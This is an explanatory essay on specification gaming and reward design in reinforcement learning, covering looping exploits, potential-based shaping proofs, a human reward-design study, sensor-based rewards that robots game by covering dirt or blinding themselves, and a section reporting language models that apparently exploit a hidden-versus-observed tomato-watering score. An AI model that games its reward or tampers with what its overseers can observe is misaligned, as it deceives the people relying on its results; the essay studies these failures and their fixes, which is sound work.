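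Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, moved from one kind of policy to the other without retraining on the proxy. They first trained ten neural networks on the true return, net clockwise progress, and all ten learned to follow the track. They then changed each network's weights in small steps to make its behaviour as different as possible from the original while approximately preserving the proxy return. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single arrow, making no net progress. A designer monitoring only the proxy return would have seen little sign of the change.

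The tie occurs because exactly half of the squares have arrows. If the designer lengthens the ring to ten squares and keeps the four arrows, a lap earns 12 − 10 = 2 points, or 0.2 per step. Over 100 steps, driving laps then has a return of 20, while going back and forth still has a return of 50. As with the lengthened corridor, changing the world makes the unintended policy strictly better under the same reward.

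In the original ring, any extra penalty q > 0 for backing off an arrow breaks the tie in favor of driving laps, because going back and forth then earns only (1 − q)/2 per step. Another option is to give 3 points for every clockwise move, whether or not it ends on an arrow. Driving laps then earns 2 per step, while going back and forth still earns 0.5.

Leike and colleagues say the exploit arises because the reward is not the change in a potential function. Without discounting, such changes add up to zero over any loop, so the boat would earn no net reward for going back and forth. It would also earn none for a lap, which brings it back to the same square. A reward for driving laps therefore has to treat the two loops differently.

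### CoastRunners and the Lego robot

In the full-sized game CoastRunners, going in circles scored more points than racing, as OpenAI reported first-hand in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The player gets points for hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

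The trained agent circled in the lagoon, knocking over three targets. The targets reappear some time after a boat knocks them over, and the agent timed its circle to hit them just as they reappeared. It also repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

The game replaces the targets on its own, so there is no action like the vacuum cleaner's dumping to penalise or remove. The time the targets take to reappear limits what the loop can earn. If each target gives p points and takes T steps to reappear, circling the three targets earns at most 3p/T per step. A designer could make the lagoon less attractive by increasing T, or remove the loop altogether by rewarding each target only once per race. The second change would also leave the agent with no reason to continue once it had hit the last target worth reaching.

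OpenAI reports that circling scored higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way, so finishing the race normally was not optimal under the game's score. It also reports that the agent scored 20% more on average than human players did. This alone would not show that the score favours circling over racing, since the human players may have been trying to win rather than to collect points.

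Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, go further and say that the reward for hitting targets made going in circles the optimal policy. The scores do not establish this, because the agent may have missed a better loop. Krakovna and colleagues present the case as a failure of reward shaping, which means adding rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. In OpenAI's account, however, the target points were the game's own score, and nobody had added them to a reward for racing.

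*Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes a Lego robot that ran the learning algorithm Sarsa on board and was trained on two tasks, with differing results. Sarsa estimates from experience how much return each action leads to. According to Krakovna's list of specification-gaming examples, the robot was supposed to follow a path and was rewarded for staying on the track. It could turn left, turn right or move forward. Instead of following the path around a curve, it learned to back up along a straight section by alternating left and right turns.

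This robot's reward was a state reward, the kind that fixed the problem with the vacuum cleaner. It failed here because it didn't reward movement along the path, which the designer wanted. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for each step it spends on the track, and hard curves make it lose the track for 2 steps of every 40-step lap. Going around then earns 38/40 = 0.95 points per step, while moving back and forth on a straight section earns 1. If the robot could take the curves perfectly, both policies would earn the same reward, as in Boat Race.

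Removing the dump action would have completely fixed the problem in the one-square world. But the Lego robot had no reverse action, and it still moved backward by combining two actions it did have.

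## Rewards for progress and subgoals

The Lego robot earned nothing for moving along the path, so an obvious fix is to add points for progress. Designers often add such points, a practice called reward shaping, even when the original reward has no fault. If the only reward comes at the goal, a learner gets no feedback until it first reaches the goal by luck, which can take a very long time in a large world. Reward shaping can shorten that wait. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function within the past year. Fifteen had shaped their latest one, 22 had refined it by trial and error, and seven had seen the agent exploit a loophole in it.

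### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, the agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They add that their reward function rewarded this behaviour (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides).

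Suppose a bicycle earns 1 point per metre of progress towards a distant goal and 0 for moving away. Riding in a circle of radius ρ brings it about 2ρ metres closer on one half of the lap and takes it back on the other. The lap is 2πρ metres long, so circling earns 1/π, or about 0.32 points per metre, whatever the radius. Riding straight earns 1 point per metre, but only until the bicycle arrives. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight earns 1,000 points in total. Circling earns the same total after about 3,142 metres, and the bicycle can keep circling to earn more.

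If turning took no time, riding straight out and straight back would earn 0.5 points per metre under this reward, which is more than circling earns. So the agent's behaviour shows that the reward favours loops, but not that the agent had found the optimal policy. Unlike the targets in CoastRunners, these points were added to help the agent learn.

Klassen gives a smaller version with no discounting. Four squares lie in a row, with the goal beyond the right-hand end. Each move between squares loses 1 point, and the move into the goal earns 100. Riding straight to the goal from the leftmost square has a return of 97. The designer then adds 3 points for each move to the right between squares. This raises the return of the direct ride to 106, but moving right and then left now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point instead of losing 2. With no time limit, the bicycle can earn more than any direct ride by going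 back and forth for long enough.

Subtracting 3 points for each move to the left fixes this. Going back and forth once then loses 2 points, as it did originally. Every route from the leftmost square to the goal gains 9 points from the shaping, even if it doubles back, so the routes' ranking does not change.

### The potential-function theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this repair. Assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add

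F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. In an endless discounted problem, the policies that were optimal before are still optimal, and no others become so. In Klassen's row, the potentials of the four squares are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1.

To prove the theorem, take any run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

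The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Everything in the middle cancels, so the sum after N steps is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows, because a finite set of states has a largest potential. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started. Hence

J′(π) = J(π) − Φ(s₀)

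for every policy π. Shaping lowers all the values by the same amount, so it preserves the whole ranking and the gaps between policies. A policy that was nearly optimal remains exactly as close to the optimum.

Klassen proves the same result from the Bellman equation, which expresses an action's value in terms of its immediate reward and the value of the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the original rewards gives the equation for the shaped rewards.

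The factor γ in front of Φ(s′) is easy to forget. Without it, at γ = 0.9, a robot that gains 1 unit of potential and loses it on the next step gets a net discounted reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the loss comes one step later and is discounted more. Each repetition adds a little more reward.

With the discount factor in place, the individual rewards can look wrong even though the total is right. Let Φ be minus the distance to a goal, and let a robot stand ten squares away. If it waits, it receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point per step, even though it makes no progress. If it steps closer, it receives 0.9 × (−9) + 10 = 1.9. But the discounted total is 10 whether the robot waits forever, which gives 1/(1 − 0.9), or walks to the goal and stays there. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common statement on this point by noting that a cycle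 can produce shaping rewards, even a positive one at every step.

The theorem also explains the dump penalty in the endless version of the one-square world. Let Φ be −1 when the floor is dirty and 0 when it is clean. Then F is 1 for sucking up the dirt and −γ for dumping it, and γ was the penalty at which looping and cleaning once had equal value. F is also 1 − γ for every step that leaves the floor dirty. If the robot receives only F, cleaning once, looping and never cleaning are all worth 1. A potential alone doesn't favor any policy, so the designer still needs a reward for the task.

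### Choosing a potential

Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals. In one of their grids, a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step, and its moves succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise go in a random direction. The robot makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per attempt, so a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another grid, the robot must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential is −t·(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals reached and t is the estimated number of steps needed to get to the goal, so it rises by t/5 with each flag.

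Both formulas approximate V*, the best expected return from each state. Klassen notes that setting Φ equal to V* would make learning easy, and the row of four squares shows why. The best returns from the squares are 97, 98, 99 and 100, and the goal has potential 0. After shaping, a move to the right earns −1 + 1 = 0, a move to the left earns −1 − 1 = −2, and the final move into the goal earns 100 − 100 = 0. An agent that maximized only its next reward would go straight to the goal. However, a designer who knew V* would already have solved the problem.

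A poor potential doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it can make that policy harder to find. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad Φ can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the world. In a maze, for instance, the square nearest the goal in a straight line may be a dead end. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) cites maze experiments from 2024 in which a reward based on the shortest path worked better than one based on simple distance.

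Many algorithms keep a table of estimated returns, called Q-values, and correct it with experience. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner receiving potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with the potentials in its table. The potentials therefore act as initial estimates, which the learner can correct with experience. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against assuming that this equivalence holds for every learning rule or for nonlinear approximations such as neural networks.

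### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If a shaping reward is not of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which adding it makes a policy optimal that is not optimal for the task reward alone. Only shaping rewards of this form are therefore safe for a designer who knows neither the transition probabilities nor the task reward. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, the converse assumes that the transition dynamics are "complete", and Jenner and colleagues proved a similar one in 2022 under weaker assumptions. The notes trace the theorem itself to work by Porteus in 1975.

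A designer who knows the world may be able to safely use a bonus that is not potential-based. Suppose the robot in the ten-step world gets 1 point per clean step, plus a bonus b each time it sucks up the dirt. This bonus is not potential-based, because sucking up the dirt and dumping it again returns the world to its earlier state but leaves the robot with b extra points. Repeating that loop earns an average of (1 + b)/2 per step, while waiting on a clean floor earns 1, so the bonus does no harm as long as b is below 1. If a later designer gives only 0.1 per clean step, the threshold falls to 0.1, and a bonus of 0.5 that was harmless before makes the robot loop. With a potential-based bonus, nobody would have to redo this calculation when the task reward changed.

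### Runs that end

When a run stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) stays in the sum. This term depends on the final state, and therefore on the policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states, each one step from the start. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should choose the second. If the start has a potential of 0, the first terminal state 1,000 and the second 10, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the first terminal state whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

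Grześ sets the potential to zero at whatever state the run stops in, so that on the last step the agent loses any potential it has built up. He had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that doesn't work because the same difference in potential can arise one step before the end. The zero-potential rule also covers runs that a time limit cuts off. A state needs zero potential only in the runs that stop there and can keep its usual potential in the others. In Klassen's row, the goal can keep its potential of 9 because every run ends the same way, so the extra term is the same for all runs.

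The rule matters especially for subgoals. Suppose an exit worth 1 point is four steps away, each step subtracts 0.1, and the designer gives a one-time bonus of 0.5 for touching a checkpoint that adds two steps to the route. Going straight to the exit has a return of 0.6, and going by way of the checkpoint has a return of 1 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. The robot therefore makes a pointless detour, even though it can collect the bonus only once. The bonus is equivalent to a potential that rises to 0.5 when the robot touches the checkpoint and stays there, even at the exit. Setting the potential to zero at the exit subtracts the 0.5, which lowers the detour's return to 0.4 and makes the direct route optimal again.

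*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) draws the same distinction for shaping rewards generated by a language model. Giving a milestone bonus only once prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which route is best. Bonuses given at every step are worse because they can favour longer runs.

### Recent work on preserving the optimum

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to extend the guarantee to rewards that weren't designed as potentials. One example is the exploration bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and can permanently distract it from the task. Two methods from 2024, PBIM and GRM, make such bonuses safe by keeping the expected bonus return at each step independent of the action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) drops that condition. Its method, ADOPS, converts any shaping reward into one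 that preserves the optimum, and it outperformed plain exploration bonuses in some environments with very sparse rewards where the older methods failed. This is consistent with the converse, which concerns fixed rewards on transitions that must be safe without any knowledge of the task.

Other work keeps the potential form but uses a model to supply the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that processes images and text to estimate how close a state is to the goal. Even if the estimates are wrong, the optimal policies stay the same, as long as terminal states have zero potential. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this holds even if the potential changes during training, so designers can improve it while the agent learns. This seems a sensible way to use an unreliable model, since its errors can slow training but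 cannot change the task.

The guarantee weakens when a reward only approximates the potential form. *TACO* (2026), on training agents to use software tools, rewards the difference between two estimates of how well the agent is doing. This is the potential form with γ = 1. But *TACO* normalises this signal across a group before applying it to whole runs, and its estimates only approximate the value of a state, so it claims no end-to-end guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) likewise treats the potential form as a guide to good local rewards. The generated rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* omit the discount correction and may include penalties for stagnation, so the paper claims no invariance for them.

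### Thirty people and four numbers

Booth and colleagues ran an experiment to see what intermediate rewards people choose on their own, using a small grid called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking at the water relieves thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 per step. The task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

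Thirty participants from four US research universities each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither].

The function [0, 0, 1, 1] expresses the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants shaped their rewards. They tried 4.1 different functions on average.

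Booth and colleagues then computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted function, using the participant's own discount factor, and compared its score on the task with that of the policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. They counted a function as valid in a layout if the scores matched. Of the 30 functions, 25 were valid with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid with them in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53%, had an optimal policy that did the wrong thing in at least one layout, so better learning could not have fixed them.

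The participants spoke aloud as they worked, and Booth and colleagues analysed the transcripts. They found that 83% of participants described ranking how good each state is. Participant P25, for example, judged being neither hungry nor thirsty best, being both worst, and being only hungry better than being only thirsty. P25's reward function was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], and its optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink for ever. Only 30% of participants remarked on how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit a state.

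### Why drinking for ever pays

We can approximately compare the average reward per step of two policies. In the first, the agent drinks forever. In the second, it forages, walking to the food when it isn't thirsty, eating until it becomes thirsty, then walking back to drink. We assume that the reward depends on the agent's condition at the end of each step, that a successful drink always leaves the agent not thirsty, that the agent takes the shortest path and turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty, and that there is no discounting. We also ignore the beginning and end of the 200 steps.

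If the food is D steps away, the agent arrives without having become thirsty with probability 0.9ᴰ. In the 4×4 grid, D ranges from 3 to 9, so this probability ranges from 73% down to 39%. One round trip, from leaving the water to finishing the next drink, then contains these expected numbers of steps:

| Condition | Formula, with Q = 0.9ᴰ | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
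| Hungry and thirsty | 11(1 − Q) | 2.98 | 6.74 |
| Hungry only | 10 − 9Q | 3.44 | 6.51 |
| Thirsty only | Q | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Neither | 9Q | 6.56 | 3.49 |
| Whole round | 21 − 10Q | 13.71 | 17.13 |

These are visit counts for one round. Multiplying them by P25's four rewards for the longer distance gives

6.74 × (−1) + 6.51 × 0.3 + 0.39 × (−0.35) + 3.49 × 1 = −1.43,

or −0.08 per step. Drinking for ever keeps the agent hungry but not thirsty and earns 0.3 at every step. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

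| Reward function | Drink for ever | Forage, 3 steps | Forage, 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| P25: [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| P23: [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| The task: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

For P25, foraging is slightly better than drinking when the food is three steps away, and drinking is better from four steps on. Booth and colleagues don't specify a layout when they describe this optimum. At three steps, the difference is small enough that a short-sighted agent would still stay at the water, because leaving risks thirst immediately and the food comes later. If thirst could also strike during a drink, drinking forever would earn P25's agent 0.17 and P23's agent about 0.45, but this wouldn't change which policy is better at either distance.

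Booth and colleagues found that P23's function works when food and water are close together and fails when they are far apart. A longer walk means more steps spent hungry and fewer spent eating, while the reward from staying at the water doesn't depend on the distance. Under the assumptions above, the function works at five steps and fails at six. With P23's other three numbers fixed, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty would have to be below 0.66 for the function to work with food three steps away, below 0.32 at nine steps, and below 0.12 at 16 steps, a distance possible in the 6×6 grid.

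P23's reward function gives a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty and a negative reward for being hungry and thirsty, even though P23 was one of the few participants who saw the danger. P23 said that the positive reward was a bad idea and that the negative reward made it worse, because the agent would collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food.

Ranking the states is not enough because no policy can stay in the best one. Staying in a mediocre state forever may be worth more than moving among states that include the best and the worst. Which is worth more depends on the map and the sizes of the four rewards, which a ranking doesn't include.

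### How much the study shows

The finding that most participants got the task wrong comes from one-hour sessions in a single domain. Seventeen participants were PhD students, five were master's students, seven were advanced undergraduates and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify as an expert. The first twelve participants worked on a 6×6 grid, where eight of their twelve reward functions failed in at least one layout, compared with eight of eighteen on the smaller 4×4 grid. People who had more time, or who were responsible for a deployed robot, might check their functions more carefully.

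Participants could also earn a $10 bonus if an agent trained with their submission finished in the top ten for total score during training. This gave them reason to prefer a reward function that taught the agent quickly, even if its optimal policy was slightly wrong. The validity test used each participant's own discount factor, so a poorly chosen one could make otherwise acceptable rewards fail.

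Many participants chose badly even when reward functions are judged by how quickly agents learn from them. Of the 22 who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 over 5,000 training runs with the DDQN algorithm, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. In a separate experiment without participants, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions at different discount factors (γ). The ranking of the functions at γ = 0.99 barely correlated with the ranking at γ = 0.8. A function tuned by watching one agent learn may therefore do poorly with another, even if its optimal policy is the intended one. Booth and colleagues suggest writing two reward functions, one to define the task and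 one to help the algorithm learn. They also see their results as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants.

A potential would have let participants encourage drinking safely. The potential could be 1 when the agent isn't thirsty and 0 when it is, with changes in the potential added to the reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. Ignoring discounting, the agent would then gain 1 point when it quenches its thirst and lose 1 when it becomes thirsty again, so it would earn nothing more by drinking repeatedly. But this reward depends on the change from one state to the next, and participants could set only one number per state. Under that limit, the unshaped [0, 0, 1, 1] was the surest choice.

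## Rewards computed from a sensor

In Hungry Thirsty, the software that ran the grid could base the reward directly on whether the agent was hungry. The designer of a cleaning robot usually has only a camera or a dust sensor to base it on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office robot whose reward depends on how many messes it sees. The robot could get the full reward by closing its eyes, disabling its vision, or covering the messes with something it can't see through.

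Amodei and colleagues trace the problem to "partially observed goals". The robot's task is to bring the office into a certain condition, but it can check that condition only through imperfect perception. They note that a reward computed from actions and observations can in principle match the true objective exactly if it uses the whole history. A robot that saw dirt a minute ago and then closed its eyes has no reason to believe the dirt is gone. If the reward were the probability that the floor is clean, given everything the robot has seen and done, it would not rise when the robot closed its eyes. But such rewards are often too complicated to use, so designers base the reward on the current sensor reading instead.

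### Covering the dirt

Suppose the dirt in the one-square world is sticky, and removing it takes two steps of scrubbing. The robot can also lay a rug over it, which takes one step, and the rug then stays there for good. A camera reads "clean" whenever no dirt is visible, and the robot gets 1 point for each step that ends with that reading. Over ten steps without discounting, the returns are:

| Behaviour | Sensor reward | Clean-floor reward |
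|---|---|---|
| Cover, then wait | 10 | 0 |
| Scrub twice, then wait | 9 | 9 |
| Wait throughout | 0 | 0 |

Covering is optimal under the sensor reward but earns nothing under the true reward. It outscores scrubbing on the sensor because it is quicker. If scrubbing took only one step, both would earn 10 from the sensor and tie, as in Boat Race. Covering's lead is 1 point however long the run lasts. In an endless run with discounting, the lead is still exactly 1, since covering earns 1/(1 − γ) and scrubbing earns γ/(1 − γ).

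Amodei and colleagues point out that capping the reward can't stop the robot from closing its eyes. A cap of 9 or lower on the total return makes covering and scrubbing equal, but no value of the cap makes scrubbing better.

The advantage of covering over scrubbing grows with the number of dirty squares. Suppose there are four, the camera reads "clean" only when it sees no dirt anywhere, and moving between squares takes no time. Scrubbing them all takes eight steps and earns 3 points. Laying four rugs takes four steps and earns 7. Capping the lens takes one step, however many squares are dirty, and earns 10.

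A sensor may also control when the run ends. *MONA* (2025) describes a grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole stops the run when it detects a block going in. The grid has two blocks, and the agent can collect more than one reward by pushing one of them into the camera's line of sight. Each step subtracts 0.01, so without discounting, a second reward offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps.

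In the one-square world, a penalty of more than 1 for laying the rug would make scrubbing optimal, provided the designer can detect the rug.

### CleaningGridWorld

Osei (2026), in the preprint *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a penalty of this kind in a larger world. A robot moves on a 5×5 grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. When the robot vacuums, it picks up the dirt in its square or, if it is at the bin with a load, drops its load into the bin. It can hold only one piece at a time. The sensor score is the number of squares that are empty or covered by a rug, while the true reward is 1 for each piece that reaches the bin.

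Osei first ran two hand-written policies for 40 steps on each of 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt ended with an average sensor score of 24.0 and a true reward of 0. The policy that carried the dirt to the bin ended with a sensor score of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. These final scores don't reflect how long each policy took. A robot that lays a rug can move on immediately, whereas one that picks up dirt has to visit the bin before it can pick up more. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, covering is therefore the better policy under the sensor reward.

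Osei then trained a neural network on increases in the sensor score, with potential-based shaping to speed up learning. In its final run, the network covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. A second network received the same reward, minus 2 each time it covered a piece of dirt and minus 2 if it was still holding one when the run ended. In its final run, this network covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces.

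The choice of cost events rests on an identity:

sensor gain = true reward + cost,

where each term is a total over the run. To prove it, take each piece of dirt separately and look at where it ends up:

| Fate of the piece | Sensor gain | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Still in the robot | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Untouched | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The identity holds in every row, so it holds for the sum. Osei's proof leaves out the last row, but this doesn't affect the result. The identity requires that dirt under a rug stays there. If the robot could later vacuum up a piece of that dirt and deliver it, the piece would add 1 to all three columns. The identity would then fail, because one side would increase by 1 and the other by 2.

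Leaving out shaping and discounting, a penalty of λ per cost event turns the training reward into

sensor gain − λ·cost = true reward + (1 − λ)·cost.

If λ is below 1, covering is still optimal when there is no time for a delivery, but it is never optimal if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 the training reward equals the true reward, and at Osei's λ = 2 the robot maximises the true reward minus the cost. A designer who can measure the sensor score and the cost can calculate the true total by subtracting the cost from the score, although Osei stresses that the network never receives the true reward, as in a real deployment where nobody can measure it.

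Discounting weakens the penalty for holding on to dirt. The robot gains 1 when it picks up a piece and loses 2 at the end of the run if it still holds that piece. At γ = 0.95, a delay of 14 steps shrinks the penalty to 0.98, so picking up a piece early and never delivering it still adds slightly to the return. Delivering it adds more, but until the network has learned the way to the bin, the reward gives it little incentive to leave the dirt alone. The network's input also lacks the step number, so its output can't depend on how soon the penalty is due.

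The identity also gives a guarantee if the designer strictly limits the cost, for instance by stopping the run when the robot reaches the limit. With at most K cost events, the true reward is at least the sensor gain minus K, so when K = 0 every point of sensor gain is a real delivery. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the robot delivers anything, since a robot that never moves satisfies it with a sensor gain of 0. Osei tested only the fixed penalty, not the strict limit.

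### Checking the totals

Osei reports that the identity held exactly for both networks, but not all of the published figures are consistent with this. Four of the 25 squares hold dirt and one holds the bin, which counts as neither empty nor covered, so every run starts with a sensor score of 20. The maximum is 24, as the hand-written covering policy confirms.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
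|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Gain from a start of 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Gain as reported | 2 | 3 |
| True reward | 0 | 2 |
| Cover actions | 2 | 0 |
| Cost as reported | 2 | 1 |

At least one figure for the network without a penalty must be wrong. The identity holds under two possible explanations. The network's final score may have been 22, or it may have been holding a third piece of dirt when the run ended, in which case both the gain and the cost were 3.

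The network with the penalty had a cost of 1 without covering anything, so it must have been holding a piece of dirt at the end. Of the four pieces, it delivered two, held one and left one on the floor. Osei nevertheless writes in the discussion that its policy involves neither concealment nor abandonment.

The penalty's contribution is also hard to determine. The second network trained for 800 episodes and the first for 500. Half of each training batch for the second network came from 20 recorded runs of an honest policy, which were not used to train the first. In an earlier version of the method, these demonstrations gradually dropped out of the network's memory, and its true performance fell back towards that of the first network. If the penalty was still in force, as it seems to have been, the demonstrations produced much of the improvement. Training one network with only the penalty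 and another with only the demonstrations would separate the two effects. Both networks trained on a single fixed layout, and Osei makes no claim about other layouts.

Even a test that found no exploits would cover only those the designer already knows about. If the robot could push dirt behind the bin, where the sensor can't detect it, the score would rise without any penalty.

### The tomato garden

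The robot in CleaningGridWorld changes what is in front of its sensor, but the agent in Leike and colleagues' tomato-watering grid changes its own view. It waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. While the agent stands on a particular square, a bucket covers its head and all the tomatoes look watered. The hidden performance function counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

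The bucket beats honest work even if the agent never has to hurry. Suppose the agent's round brings it back to each tomato every 20 steps. A tomato is then watered for an average of

(1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + … + 0.97¹⁹)/20 = 76%

of the time, compared with an apparent 100% under the bucket. Meanwhile, if all the tomatoes start out watered and the agent stays under the bucket, only about 5% of them are still watered after 100 steps. When Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow here, both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes.

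*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tested four language models on a text version of this grid, with 50 steps per run and no training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an average observed score of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it gained nothing from the bucket, but its score was only a third of the estimated maximum of 15. GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with using the bucket, but it is weaker evidence of an optimal exploit, because staying under the bucket would give an observed score of about 55. The prompts also left out the task, so a model could have stepped on the bucket without knowing its effect.

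Leike and colleagues admit that the test may seem unfair. They ask how an agent is supposed to know that the bucket only changes what the agent sees, rather than watering all the tomatoes at once as a sprinkler would.

### Two worlds with the same readings

Everitt and colleagues show that, in general, an agent can't determine whether the rewards it observes are the true ones. Their corrupt-reward MDP is an ordinary MDP plus a corruption function that turns true rewards into observed ones. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The corruption function then maps every true reward in the shower to 1 and leaves rewards elsewhere unchanged.

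The agent knows neither the true rewards nor the corruption function. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for the world it is in. They prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

The proof assumes that all true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and pairs each world with a mirror world. A state with true reward R in the original world has true reward 1 − R in the mirror world. The corruption function also changes, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and therefore behaves the same way. If its true return over t steps is G in one world, its true return is t − G in the other.

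Let M and m be the highest and lowest true returns possible in the first world. The agent's regret there is M − G. In the mirror world the highest return is t − m, so its regret is

(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of that.

In the world with the rug, t is 10, M is 9 and m is 0. A robot that scrubs has no regret in this world and a regret of 9 in the mirror world, where the designer dislikes clean floors and is happy with dirt under a rug. A robot that covers the dirt has a regret of 9 in the first world and none in the mirror world. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between scrubbing and covering has an expected regret of 4.5 in each world.

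A designer would dismiss the mirror world as absurd, but the robot needs information besides its readings to rule it out. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. They take it as a reason to state exactly how the two are related.

Some plausible assumptions are too weak to ensure that an agent does well. Suppose only a few states can be corrupt, high true rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that treats the readings as evidence and maximises expected true reward can still do badly. Once it has explored, it settles in whichever state looks best, and in some world that fits all its observations, that state is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with n possibly corrupt states in which this agent's regret per step approaches 1 −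 1/n, or 0.9 with ten states. An agent that maximises the observed reward does equally badly.

### Getting evidence from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so if the shower gives a false reading, the agent has no other reading to check it against. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in a different state, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

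Suppose two states each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state gives false readings. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), but they could also be (0, 0) if the second reading is false, or (1, 1) if the first is. An agent with decoupled feedback can get readings for both states from each state. If it reads (0, 1) in both, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because otherwise both states would be giving false readings.

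If at most q states are corrupt, an agent that can observe a state's reward from more than 2q other states can learn that reward, because most of the readings must be right. It can also learn the reward from a single reading taken in a state that the designer has made safe, such as the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues expect human evaluations and stories to meet these conditions more easily than watching what people do, since people's actions mostly give the agent information about nearby states.

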